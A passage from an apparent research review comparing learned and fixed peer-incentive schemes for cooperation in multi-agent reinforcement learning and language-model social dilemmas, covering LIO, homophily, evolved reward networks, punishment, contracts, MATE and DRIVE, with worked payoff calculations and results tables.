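This shows that the constraint helps, but not why. These agents learn incentives as ordinary actions, so they also face the delay between giving a reward and benefiting from it, which LIO was designed to overcome. Homophily gives every agent an immediate signal to copy similar agents, which would speed up learning even without free-riding. In a recording, an agent that has learned to leave rewarding to others looks the same as one that hasn't learned to give rewards.

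In another ablation, agents counted the incentives they received while learning what to give. They rewarded each other constantly, regardless of behavior, and performance fell in every game. A further ablation allowed incentives of any size instead of three fixed choices. It did worse than the version without homophily in three-agent Cleanup and in Harvest, and Dong and colleagues suspect that the larger range of options made good incentives harder to find. But they built this version from LIO's code and raised the penalty for giving incentives to 0.1, 1,000 times the value LIO had used in Cleanup. The higher penalty alone could explain the drop.

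### Evolving a reward function for the whole group

If all agents have the same incentive function, none has a reason to leave the rewarding to others. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested this idea and two looser arrangements in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*.

Their agents have two modules. A policy network chooses actions and learns by reinforcement learning. A reward network adds something to the agent's extrinsic reward:

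total reward of i = extrinsic reward of i + u(recent rewards of all five players)

The reward network changes more slowly, by evolution. In a population of 50, copies of successful networks, with small random changes to their weights, replace less successful ones. The network has only two hidden units and, for five players, 14 parameters. Its only input is a record of each player's recent rewards, in which a reward counts half as much after about 27 steps.

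A reward network produces reward for its own agent, so it isn't strictly a peer incentive. But when all five players share one network, it works much like a planner's incentive function, because a single rule determines what each player gains from the others' success.

Wang and colleagues varied how they grouped agents for an episode and what made a reward network successful.

| Grouping of agents | Reward network | Selected for | Result in Cleanup and Harvest |
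|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | Total return of about 0 and 400 |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | – | Same as random grouping without a network |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high in both |
| Random | One shared by all five players | The group's total return | As high as the row above |

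When players are grouped at random, an agent whose reward network makes it clean the river earns less than the players who stay in the orchard, so evolution removes that network. Wang and colleagues' assortative matchmaking groups players by cooperativeness, which puts cleaners with other cleaners. These groups earn more than groups of defectors, so their reward networks spread. The shared network achieves this without sorting because it competes only with other groups' networks.

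The reward function was learned in all these experiments, so the difference between failure and success came from the selection scheme, which the designers supplied. For assortative matchmaking, the designers also had to define cooperation. In Cleanup they counted the steps an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest they ranked agents as more cooperative if they earned less relative to the average.

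The shared network doesn't need such a measure, but the comparison changes two things at once, because all players have the same network and evolution selects it by the group's return. Wang and colleagues didn't test separate networks selected by the group's return, so the results don't show whether sharing the network matters or only the selection objective does.

Learning still fitted the weights to each game, which a fixed formula might not have done. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in the network's last layer ended up near zero, and Wang and colleagues think that valuing other players' rewards was enough. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to react to others taking too many apples.

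Performance was generally lower and less stable when the network received each player's expected future reward instead of its recent reward, probably because agents first had to learn to predict future rewards. In both versions, the network had perfect access to every player's recent or expected rewards, which real agents would seldom have.

Evolution also paired each shared network with many policies, so a network couldn't succeed by suiting only one set of partners. This might prevent some of the failures of frozen incentive functions, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that by training new agents under a frozen network.

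### Is the cost of enforcement really the problem?

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, provide a check on the diagnosis from evolutionary game theory. Their players don't learn by reinforcement; they imitate others who earn more. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with punishers and rewarders, the payoffs in a large, randomly mixing population are

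punisher's payoff = cooperator's payoff − ε × (share of defectors)

rewarder's payoff = cooperator's payoff − ε × (share of everyone else)

where ε is the cost of one punishment or reward. The punisher's disadvantage has the same form as in the ten-agent game. That agreement is weak evidence, since both models assume that punishers pay for every defector they meet. The second formula supports the earlier point that fines cost less than rewards once cooperation is common.

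The model gives stronger evidence when an outside institution hands out subsidies. If the group lacks enforcement, subsidising enforcers should help more than subsidising cooperators. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing against four neighbours. Subsidising plain cooperators left cooperation at about the same level as having no institution. Cooperation was highest when the institution subsidised punishers, alone or together with rewarders.

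With ε = 0.6, however, cooperation died out under every subsidy when a peer's reward or punishment changed the target's payoff by 0.4 or 1. The choice of subsidy mattered only when the change was 3. Defectors also survived in every case. Punishers did more to promote cooperation, but rewarders did more to raise the total payoff, because a punishment lowers both players' payoffs, while a reward can raise the recipient's payoff by more than it lowers the giver's.

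*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents can learn to punish. It gave several existing methods a way to punish and tested them in Coin and three other sequential dilemmas. Most failed to learn useful punishment. One of these, which failed in all four games, had a separate network for punishing, trained to maximise the whole group's reward, so it had no motive to leave punishment to others. That kind of free-riding, the second-order dilemma, therefore can't be the only obstacle, and agents also find it hard to learn whom to punish. Poor tuning of these baselines may also account for part of the failure.

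Tang and colleagues' own method takes the decision to punish away from the agent. Each agent first trains a detector to predict which actions of another agent would hurt its own reward most. It then fines actions that the detector flags, with a probability that starts at 1 and falls if earlier fines haven't reduced defection. In a public goods game where five agents each hold 1 unit and the pot triples, an agent learns to contribute if

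3/5 − 1 + 4δ > 0

where δ is the fine from each of the four others. A fine above 0.1 is enough in theory. The cost of punishing doesn't appear, because an agent has to pay it whether it contributes or not. In simulations the cost still mattered when fines were small. A fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if punishing cost no more than 0.4, while fines of 0.3 or more worked at every cost up to 1.4.

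Tang and colleagues also removed the two parts of the method in turn and measured the group's total reward over five seeds.

| Version | Coin | Foraging game with 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 439 |
| Random network in place of the trained detector | 0.01 | 61 |
| Punishment probability fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 439 |

Adjusting the probability made almost no difference when all agents used the method, though it saved money against opponents that never changed. The method depends much more on its detector than on this adjustment. The designers also supplied the obligation to punish and set the fines to offset the gains from defecting.

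Voluntary punishment can work in some settings. Dasgupta and Musolesi had five learning agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for ten rounds and decide after each round whether to punish their partner. Punishment promoted cooperation, and did so more when agents had public reputations and could choose their partners.

The second-order dilemma is weaker in this setting because an agent that reforms its own partner gets much of the benefit itself, whereas in a group of ten it would share the benefit with everyone. The designers also decided which punishments were just. An agent lost 10 for punishing a cooperator, but for punishing a defector it got back enough to end with a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. A just punishment also improved the agent's reputation.

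Recent results with language models are mixed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models with collective rewards, reports that without punishment, contributions to a public good fell from 81% of each agent's endowment to 31% within 50 training steps. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training.

But the option to punish isn't always enough to sustain cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied language models in public goods games with costly sanctions. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional models in that experiment contributed 69–94%, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27–63% and explicitly reasoned their way into free-riding.

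### Does homophily build in the answer?

A rule that makes similar agents enforce alike removes much of the free-riding on enforcement by design. A critic could therefore say that Dong and colleagues didn't show agents learning to overcome the second-order dilemma, because the training objective rules out the behaviour that causes it.

Dong and colleagues answer that homophily doesn't require anyone to identify cooperation or defection, and the mathematics supports them. The homophily term has the same value whether every apple picker rewards the cleaners or none does, and in the ten-agent game it drives out punishers when they are in the minority. In Cleanup, the agents had to learn from the game's rewards that cleaning was worth rewarding, whereas assortative matchmaking scores cleaning as cooperative from the start.

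The measure of similarity is harder to defend as neutral. The clustering uses the amounts that agents harvest and clean, the same quantities that separate free riders from contributors in these games. Like designing LIO's cleaning-beam input, choosing these quantities requires knowing what the dilemma is about. They give weaker information than LIO's input because they don't single out one action to reward, but a designer might not know which quantities to choose in an unfamiliar game.

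Agents must also be able to see what incentives others give to third parties. An agent that could hide which incentives it gave, or that it gave none, would escape the pressure to conform.

Homophily specifies which agents should agree, but they still learn what to agree on. Its reliability depends on how well the designer's groups match the roles in the game. If the clustering put a cleaner in the same group as the apple pickers, the homophily term would push it to reward other cleaners as the pickers do, although it gains nothing from the orchard. Dong and colleagues don't report a test that groups agents by uninformative features, such as their movements. Such a test would show how much of the stability comes from choosing the right features.

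## Experiments that compare forms of reward function on the same data

Dong and colleagues added a constraint to a learned incentive function but kept its general form, whereas Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) varied the form in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*. They recorded 500 games of a shared-orchard dilemma and fitted three kinds of reward function to them: a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network.

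The designers fit a single function of the game's state, and both agents receive its value as extra reward while learning. This reward doesn't come from another agent, so no agent gives anything up to provide it and there is no second-order dilemma. Both agents get the same amount in a given state, regardless of which one left the apples on the tree. The study can therefore show how well each form of function can be fitted to limited data, but not whether self-interested agents would learn such a function or keep giving rewards under it.

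### From recorded games to a ranking

The orchard is an 8-by-8 grid with a central tree of 16 apples and two agents that can see the whole grid. As in Harvest, apples regrow faster when more of them remain. In the recorded games, the agents moved at random for 1,000 steps. At step 500, a disruption removed some of the apples but always left at least one so that the game could continue.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then scored each game for cooperative resilience, which is how well the group's welfare holds up after a disruption. They tracked each agent's total consumption, the number of apples available, the inequality of consumption, and a hunger index based on the time between meals. For each indicator k, they compared the disrupted game with an undisturbed baseline:

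ρₖ = (t_d + F × Δt_f + R × Δt_r) / (t_d + Δt_f + Δt_r)

Here t_d is the time of the disruption, Δt_f is the time from there to the worst point, and Δt_r is the time from the worst point to the end. F and R are the average ratios of disrupted to undisturbed performance in those two periods. (The printed definition uses a sum over time instead of an average, but then an undisturbed game wouldn't score 1, as it is meant to.)

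Suppose an indicator stays at its normal level for 500 steps, averages 60% of that level over the next 100 as it falls to its worst point, and averages 80% over the last 400. Its score is (500 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.8 × 400) / 1,000 = 0.88. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the indicators' scores, which a single weak indicator lowers more than it would lower the ordinary mean. If four indicators score 1 and a fifth scores 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.83, while the ordinary mean is 0.9.

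### Fitting a reward function to the ranking

The scores put the 500 games in order. A good reward function should add up to a higher total over a more resilient game than over a less resilient one. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried two ways of turning this requirement into a loss that training can reduce. If g is the total for the more resilient game minus the total for the less resilient one, the losses for that pair are

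margin-based loss = max(0, δ − g)

probabilistic loss = log(1 + e^(−g))

The margin-based loss is zero once the better game leads by at least δ. With δ = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.4. The probabilistic loss uses g to estimate how likely each game is to be the better one. A lead of 0.6 corresponds to a 65% chance of the right order and a loss of 0.44. This loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

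Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues either fixed the margin δ at 1 or set it to the difference between the two games' resilience scores. A fixed margin requires the same lead for two nearly tied games as for two very different ones. They also tried picking pairs at random, as neighbours in the ranking, or as a mixture of both. Neighbours are hard to tell apart because their scores are so close. If 500 scores were spread evenly over a range of 0.5, neighbours would differ by only 0.001, and much of their order would be due to chance.

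The margin-based method has six versions, one for each pairing of two margins with three ways of picking pairs, and the probabilistic method has three. Combining these nine versions with three forms of reward function gives 27 configurations.

Even when a reward function fits the ranking well, the ranking doesn't determine two of its properties that affect how agents behave. The first is the general level of the reward. All the recorded games lasted 1,000 steps, so adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every game's total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. But an agent in training can end a game early by eating the last apple. If 400 steps remain, adding 0.1 per step increases the reward for continuing by 40, and subtracting 0.1 reduces it by 40.

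A ranking also doesn't determine the scale of the learned reward. Doubling every learned reward leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles the weight of the learned term relative to the reward for eating an apple. So something other than the data has to set how much the group's welfare counts relative to an agent's own.

### Which form won

To test the fitted functions, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues trained new agents for 500 episodes with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Some agents received only the learned reward, while others received a hybrid of the learned reward and their own reward for eating apples.

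Resilience alone was a poor basis for choosing a function. Several functions fitted with the probabilistic loss scored high on it by making agents so cautious that they ate little, and a group that harvests little may have little to lose in a disruption. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore used four criteria: high resilience, high total reward, few episodes in which an agent ate the last apple, and little variation between episodes. They selected a hybrid function that used hand-chosen features and the margin-based loss.

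The function passed one of the harder tests of reliability. It came entirely from random play, and fresh agents then learned under it without further correction. LIO's functions proved unreliable in the same situation. It is less clear how much of this success is due to learning. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that the features encode expert knowledge of the game, which makes this form the least general of the three. They add that the weights still have to be learned, since the same features don't automatically produce good behaviour without the ranking.

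The behaviour of the trained agents also reflects the hand-chosen features, which reward agents for keeping apart and for being near plentiful apples. Under the winning reward, the agents divided the labour, with one roaming widely and the other staying along the right-hand edge to harvest. With standard rewards, both agents crowded into the same corner and competed for the same apples.

### How much the winning reward improved

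Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues evaluated the winner in 500 longer episodes with disruptions that differed from those in the original data. Over 5,000 steps, the orchard lost apples, then apples regrew more slowly for a while, and finally one agent moved at random for 150 steps. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes.

The designers compared the winner with random play, with PPO agents that received 1 for each apple, and with QMIX, a method that trains a team by combining the agents' separate value estimates. With a reward of 1 per apple, the QMIX agents drifted toward areas without apples, so the designers raised their reward to 10. The winner beat all three on apples eaten and on how long the orchard lasted. In resilience, which its reward function had been fitted to promote, it significantly beat random play and PPO but not QMIX.

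The designers then applied the best-performing method to a larger game with four agents and three trees on a 16-by-16 grid. A tree disappeared permanently once agents had stripped it. They fitted a new reward function to 400 random games and ran 50 evaluation episodes of 2,000 steps each.

| | Hybrid reward | Standard PPO | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 0.274 ± 0.293 |
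| Apples eaten | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Steps before the episode ended | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Episodes in which an agent ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The difference between 6 and 25 is much larger than luck within episodes would produce. Episodes also lasted significantly longer and rewards were higher, but the gain in resilience over standard PPO wasn't significant. That null result is weak evidence because scores vary so much between episodes. By a standard approximation, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.075 would take about 500 episodes per method, ten times as many as the experiment used. The comparison with QMIX in the small game had 500 episodes, so it is stronger evidence that the new reward adds little resilience beyond what another training method achieves.

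Neither evaluation compares the three forms of function, because Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues selected hand-chosen features as the best form in the original small game and tested only that form further. A network might have performed better or worse under the new disruptions or in the larger orchard. Playing more episodes with the same trained agents also would not show whether a second round of training would give the same result.

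### Too little data or the wrong form?

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the two forms that use the raw state were probably "underpowered rather than fundamentally flawed", because 500 ranked games are very few for such a large space of situations. They therefore do not conclude from the result that reward functions need hand-chosen features.

A rough count supports them. If the 16 apples grow at fixed places, the orchard can have 65,536 patterns of apples, and the two agents can stand in about 4,000 arrangements. That makes more than 260 million states, of which 500 games of 1,000 steps can visit at most about one in 500. The games also provide few labels. All 124,750 comparisons between pairs of games come from 500 scores, and each score covers a whole game without identifying which steps were good.

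Apart from noise that no function could predict, a learned function's expected squared error is the sum of two parts. Bias is the error that remains because the function can't take the right shape, and variance is the error from fitting accidents of the particular data. Restricting the function usually increases bias and reduces variance, which is called the bias-variance trade-off. More data reduces only variance.

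Suppose an orchard can be in 20 conditions, and a designer estimates the value of each from noisy observations. The observations are spread evenly over the conditions and have a noise variance of 4. The true values differ from their overall average by a mean squared amount of 0.5. A rigid function assigns the same value to every condition, so with n observations its expected squared error is 0.5 + 4/n. A free function estimates each condition separately. It has no bias, but each estimate uses only a twentieth of the data, so its expected squared error is 80/n.

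| Observations | One value for all conditions | A separate value for each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 152 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The rigid function's error is less than a third of the free function's with 40 observations, but more than twice as large with 400. An experimenter who stopped at 40 would correctly report that structure helps, but could wrongly conclude that it is necessary. The number of observations at which the free function becomes more accurate depends on the game and on the quality of the structure. It rises from 152 to about 16,000 if there are 2,000 conditions instead of 20, and to 1,520 if there are 20 conditions but a better rigid function, whose bias adds only 0.05. Good hand-chosen features can therefore give lower error even with many observations without being necessary.

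A neural network needs far less data than this kind of table because it doesn't estimate every state separately. The argument still applies to it, though, and lack of data is a plausible reason why it did worse. That explanation is less convincing for the weighted sum of raw state variables, which is itself a simple, restricted function.

In a simple example, two agents can each stand at the left or right end of a corridor, and the group does better when they are apart. If the state lists each agent's position separately, a weighted sum scores each position on its own and adds the two scores. The two arrangements with the agents apart (left–right and right–left) then have the same combined score as the two with them together, so the function can't rate both of the first pair above both of the second, however much data it has. Adding a hand-made feature for the distance between agents fixes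 this, and a network can learn such a feature.

Training the network may also settle on a poor solution, even when the data contain enough information for a good one, because its fitting problem isn't convex. The problem is convex for both weighted sums, so a solver can find their best weights.

The kind of data may matter as much as the amount. Random agents seldom harvest carefully for long, so even many random games would contain few examples of the behaviour that trained agents should reach. McKinney and colleagues found the opposite problem in their running task, where a reward function learned from well-trained agents' data failed to guide agents at the start of training. A feature such as the number of apples left keeps its meaning in unfamiliar situations, while a network's output can be arbitrary.

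An experiment could separate these explanations by fitting all three forms to 500, 5,000 and 50,000 games, several times each. Before training any agents, the experimenters would check how often each function puts unseen pairs of games in the right order. If the network lacks data, its accuracy should keep rising and eventually match or pass that of the hand-chosen features. If it levels off below them, the cause is the form or the way of fitting it. Two further comparisons would help:

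- A network that receives the hand-chosen features as input would separate the value of good inputs from the value of a simple formula.
- Games recorded from partly trained agents, in the same number as the random games, would separate the kind of data from the amount.

The first increase in data would be practical. Recording 5,000 random games takes 5 million steps, or 10 million with a separate undisturbed run for each, and requires no learning. By comparison, testing 27 configurations takes at least 13.5 million steps, because each requires training agents for 500 episodes, or 500,000 steps.

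### Incentives that language models write

A reward function can also be a program, which, like a neural network, can express almost any rule. But a language model that writes the program draws on knowledge from its training, and this knowledge may replace much of the data that a network would need from the game.

Most experiments with such programs involve a single agent or a team with a shared goal. In Urgun and Gungor's experiments with cooking games, a language model proposes several reward programs at a time. Agents train from scratch with each program, and the method keeps the programs whose agents score best on the original task. This score excludes the reward from the program itself, so a program can't be selected just for giving larger rewards. The language model then receives a summary of the results and proposes new programs.

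Before selecting a reward program for a social dilemma, someone would have to decide whose score to use. A program selected for the group's total return would act as a central planner, while one selected for a single agent's return might help that agent exploit the others. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies a similar limit in Eureka, an earlier system that writes and refines reward code but can't determine by itself what good performance is.

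Restricting what the language model may write can also go wrong. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) lets the model choose only the settings of a fixed reward formula, such as its overall strength and the weights of its components, instead of writing arbitrary code. The formula is a kind of potential-based shaping, which gives each state a value Φ and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, so an agent can't gain overall by taking a detour to collect them. This is a useful safeguard in the cooperative foraging game where *LLM-ALSO* uses it. But Urgun and Gungor cite a proof that such shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, meaning the outcomes from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the reference game mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium. A restriction that makes rewards safe for a team would thus rule out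 every incentive that resolves the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) use language models to write code for the agents' policies, rather than their incentives, in social dilemmas such as Cleanup. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, one program controls all ten agents, so their cooperation results from joint optimisation and doesn't depend on any agent having an incentive to cooperate.

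More direct evidence comes from language models that design payments for games they play themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other one-shot dilemmas, instructing each model to maximise its own points. Under the contract mechanism, every player proposes a set of payments that depend on the players' actions and sum to zero. The players choose one proposal by approval voting, then play the game with those payments in force.

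In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract that makes each defector pay the other player 1.5 is enough to make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel when both defect.

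Tewolde and colleagues rescaled payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation. Averaged over all games and pairings of models, payoffs were 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.80 with contracts. They were 0.70 when players delegated their moves to a mediator, whose plan they also proposed and voted on, and 0.59 when players repeated the game with the same partners. In a simulated population where more successful models replaced less successful ones, payoffs rose to nearly 1 with contracts but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism.

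The models reached this result without being trained to play these games, which supports the idea that prior knowledge can substitute for data. But the games are small, the prompts describe them completely, and the models were already familiar with at least the Prisoner's Dilemma from their training. The contract rules also supply a lot of structure. Payments must balance and are automatically binding, and the players vote to adopt a single contract. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, each player could make promises alone, which could undermine cooperation.

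Results also varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get from universal cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. In a Stag Hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added as a check, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for the two weakest models. They suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models, especially in more complex games.

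*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares forms of agreement more directly. Two copies of a language model cross a 4-by-4 board of red and blue squares. Each move uses a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts with chips of only one colour. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they can break those promises. Before play starts, they may negotiate a contract about which squares each will supply chips for when the other moves.

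In one version, a separate language model turns the agreement into a structured list of squares, payers and colours, which both players must approve. The game then enforces the agreement automatically, and a player who can't make a payment when it is due scores zero. In another version, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the separate model rereads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers a move.

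On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished 79% of the time with structured contracts, 61% without a contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player, too few to finish without further trades. Players with structured contracts proposed 3.0 such trades per game, while those with ordinary-language contracts proposed only 1.4 and were more likely to cite the contract as a reason for declining a trade. Wyse and colleagues conclude that ordinary language made the models rely too heavily on an insufficient agreement.

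Only players with a structured contract saw and approved an explicit list of what they had agreed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contract's form. A short written summary that both players had to approve might have worked just as well. Wyse and colleagues also ran most models only once per board. All six models date from 2025, so more capable ones might handle prose better.

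Who benefited from a contract depended on what it could cover. When one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, contracts about squares split the obligations equally in 49% of cases and raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% over play without a contract. The stronger player had no significant gain. A different contract let players share the points they earned for finishing, and in 39% of those boards only one player received anything. The models negotiated all the terms, but the designers had already chosen whether contracts covered squares or points.

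## Learned incentives against fixed exchange rules

The language models in these experiments still had to work out their own terms. A designer can go further and fix the whole rule for exchanging rewards, so that agents learn only how to act under it. Researchers have compared LIO with three such rules: a penalty for unequal rewards, a token of constant size, and an exchange of reward differences.

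### A penalty for inequality

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of human fairness from behavioural economics. An inequity-averse agent loses reward both when it earns less than others and when it earns more:

total reward of i = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is agent i's extrinsic reward, and eᵢ is a running total of its recent rewards, with older ones counting less. The running total is necessary because two agents rarely pick an apple at the same step. Hughes and colleagues liken the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Under this rule, each agent changes only its own reward and transfers none to the others.

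The guilt and envy terms helped in different games. In five-agent Cleanup, guilt led two agents to clean consistently, because cleaning is the quickest way to let the others catch up. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to keep the orchard productive. It punished agents that overharvested with a beam that takes 1 reward from the agent firing it and 50 from the target, although the group lost a great deal of reward this way. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because the others could exploit a few guilty agents.

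Much of the benefit came from the timing of the penalty. An agent that overharvests receives the penalty immediately, long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

In the reference game, the rule has a simple threshold. A player that defects on a cooperator gets T − β(T − S), so it does better to cooperate only if

β > (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/3

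Against a defector, envy makes cooperating even less attractive, because the cooperator falls behind. Inequity aversion can therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, but it can't make cooperation the better choice against a defector. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and a β of 0.05, far below the threshold. Those weights suit games with a fining beam, which the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks.

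### A token of constant size

Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE) lets agents thank each other with a token, an extra reward of fixed size x. The exchange has two phases at every step (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024, *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

1. Each agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected, that is, whether r + γV(next) − V(now) ≥ 0. V is its learned estimate of future return. If so, it sends a token to every neighbour.
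2. Each neighbour that receives a token checks whether its own step, with the token added, went at least as well as expected. If so, it sends a token back. If not, it sends a penalty of −x.

An agent trains on its extrinsic reward plus the largest token and the lowest reply it received. Because only the lowest reply counts, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise an agent, even if all the others are content.

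When a player defects on a cooperator, it sends a token, the exploited player rejects it, and the defector loses x. Two cooperators accept each other's tokens and gain 2x each. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection against either move if

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

In the reference game, the threshold is max(1, 1/3) = 1, which is the token value that Phan and colleagues used. If all payoffs triple, the threshold rises to 3.

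The formula gives only a lower limit on token size, but tokens can also be too large. If the payoffs shrink to a tenth, a token of 1 is ten times the threshold. An exploited player that receives −0.3 from the game and 1 from the token then ends up with 0.7, more than any payoff in the game. It may well accept, and the defector then gains a token instead of losing one. Phan and colleagues saw something similar in four-agent Coin. With tokens above 1, a single agent often managed to "bribe" the others to move away so that it could take the coins. Of the five sizes they tried there, from 0.25 to 4, only a token of 1 gave a higher total reward than LIO. In Harvest with 12 agents, sizes from 0.5 to 2 all worked well, but with a token of 4, agents earned more by rewarding each other for doing nothing than by picking apples.

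The exchange also depends on V, which is learned. Phan and colleagues tested a version that instead compares each reward with the agent's average past reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those agents ended up defecting, as ordinary learners did.

### Exchanging reward differences

Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), by Altmann and colleagues, has no constant to set. An agent whose step went at least as well as expected tells its neighbours what reward it just received. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current training epoch and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, each agent uses only the lowest difference it received and the lowest it sent.

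Suppose one player in the reference game keeps defecting on a cooperator. The defector reports 0, and the cooperator, whose average is −3, replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward becomes 0 − 3 = −3, and the cooperator's becomes −3 + 3 = 0, so the rule has swapped T and S. Players who choose the same action earn the same reward, so their differences are zero and R and P don't change. Cooperating now earns more than defecting whether the other player cooperates (R > S) or defects (T > P). Both inequalities hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change this.

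The swap is complete only for sustained defection. If two players cooperate for 99 rounds and one defects in the hundredth, the other's average is −1.02, so the defector ends up with 0 − 1.02 = −1.02. This is only 0.02 less than the −1 it would have received for cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that a single lucky or unlucky step wouldn't trigger a large transfer.

Under DRIVE, cooperation is provably the dominant choice in the two-player game, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change this. For longer games such as Coin, the theorem shows only that rescaling leaves DRIVE's learning unchanged if each agent normalises its returns. It doesn't show that the agents will cooperate. Another proof covers networks of agents in which every linked pair plays a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it assumes a separate exchange for each pair, whereas the tested version uses the lowest difference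 across all neighbours.

### The changed payoffs side by side

Altmann and colleagues compare the methods by the payoffs they produce in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table below, x_C and x_D are LIO's incentives for cooperating and defecting, as in the earlier proof.

| Method | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | R | S | T | P |
| Inequity aversion | R | S − α(T − S) | T − β(T − S) | P |
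| MATE | R + 2x | S + x | T − x | P |
| DRIVE | R | T | S | P |
| LIO | R + x_C | S + x_C | T + x_D | P + x_D |

The next table shows how much a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting, first against a cooperator and then against a defector. It uses the published weights for inequity aversion, a token of 1 for MATE, and LIO payments of 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

| Method | Reference game | All payoffs tripled |
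|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Inequity aversion | −0.85, −16 | −2.55, −48 |
| MATE | 2, 0 | 0, −2 |
| DRIVE | 2, 2 | 6, 6 |
| LIO | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

MATE is fixed and LIO is learned, but both fail in the tripled game because the size of their payments doesn't depend on the current scale of the rewards. LIO can raise its payment, but only to its cap of 3, which gives a tie. Scale doesn't affect inequity aversion's threshold for β, which is a ratio, but the published weights don't meet that threshold in either game.

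### What happened when the rewards changed

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with 12 agents. Each run lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE achieved the most cooperation in Coin and Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-agent Coin, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE was about as cooperative as the best alternatives.

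They then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways:

- a steady increase, from the original size to five times that size
- an exponential decline to about 2% of the original size
- a stepwise increase that starts at ten times the original size and reaches about 13 times
- a fading wave, which falls to zero three times and ends near zero.

DRIVE's results barely changed under the first three reward changes. Under the wave, cooperation dipped briefly whenever the rewards approached zero, because there was no dilemma left to learn from, and recovered afterwards. MATE held up only in Harvest under the steady increase. In every other case its cooperation fell significantly, sometimes below the level of agents with no incentives. LIO held up under all four changes in four-agent Coin but deteriorated in the other games, most of all under the wave. Inequity aversion never did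 better than ordinary learning in either version of Coin.

Some of LIO's failures follow directly from its cap on incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the steady increase makes defecting worth more than 3 per round after epoch 2,000, and the stepwise increase makes it worth at least 10 from the start. No incentive within the cap can offset either amount. Shrinking rewards cause a problem for the agent giving the incentive, because it benefits less from a cooperative partner while the charge for the incentive stays the same.

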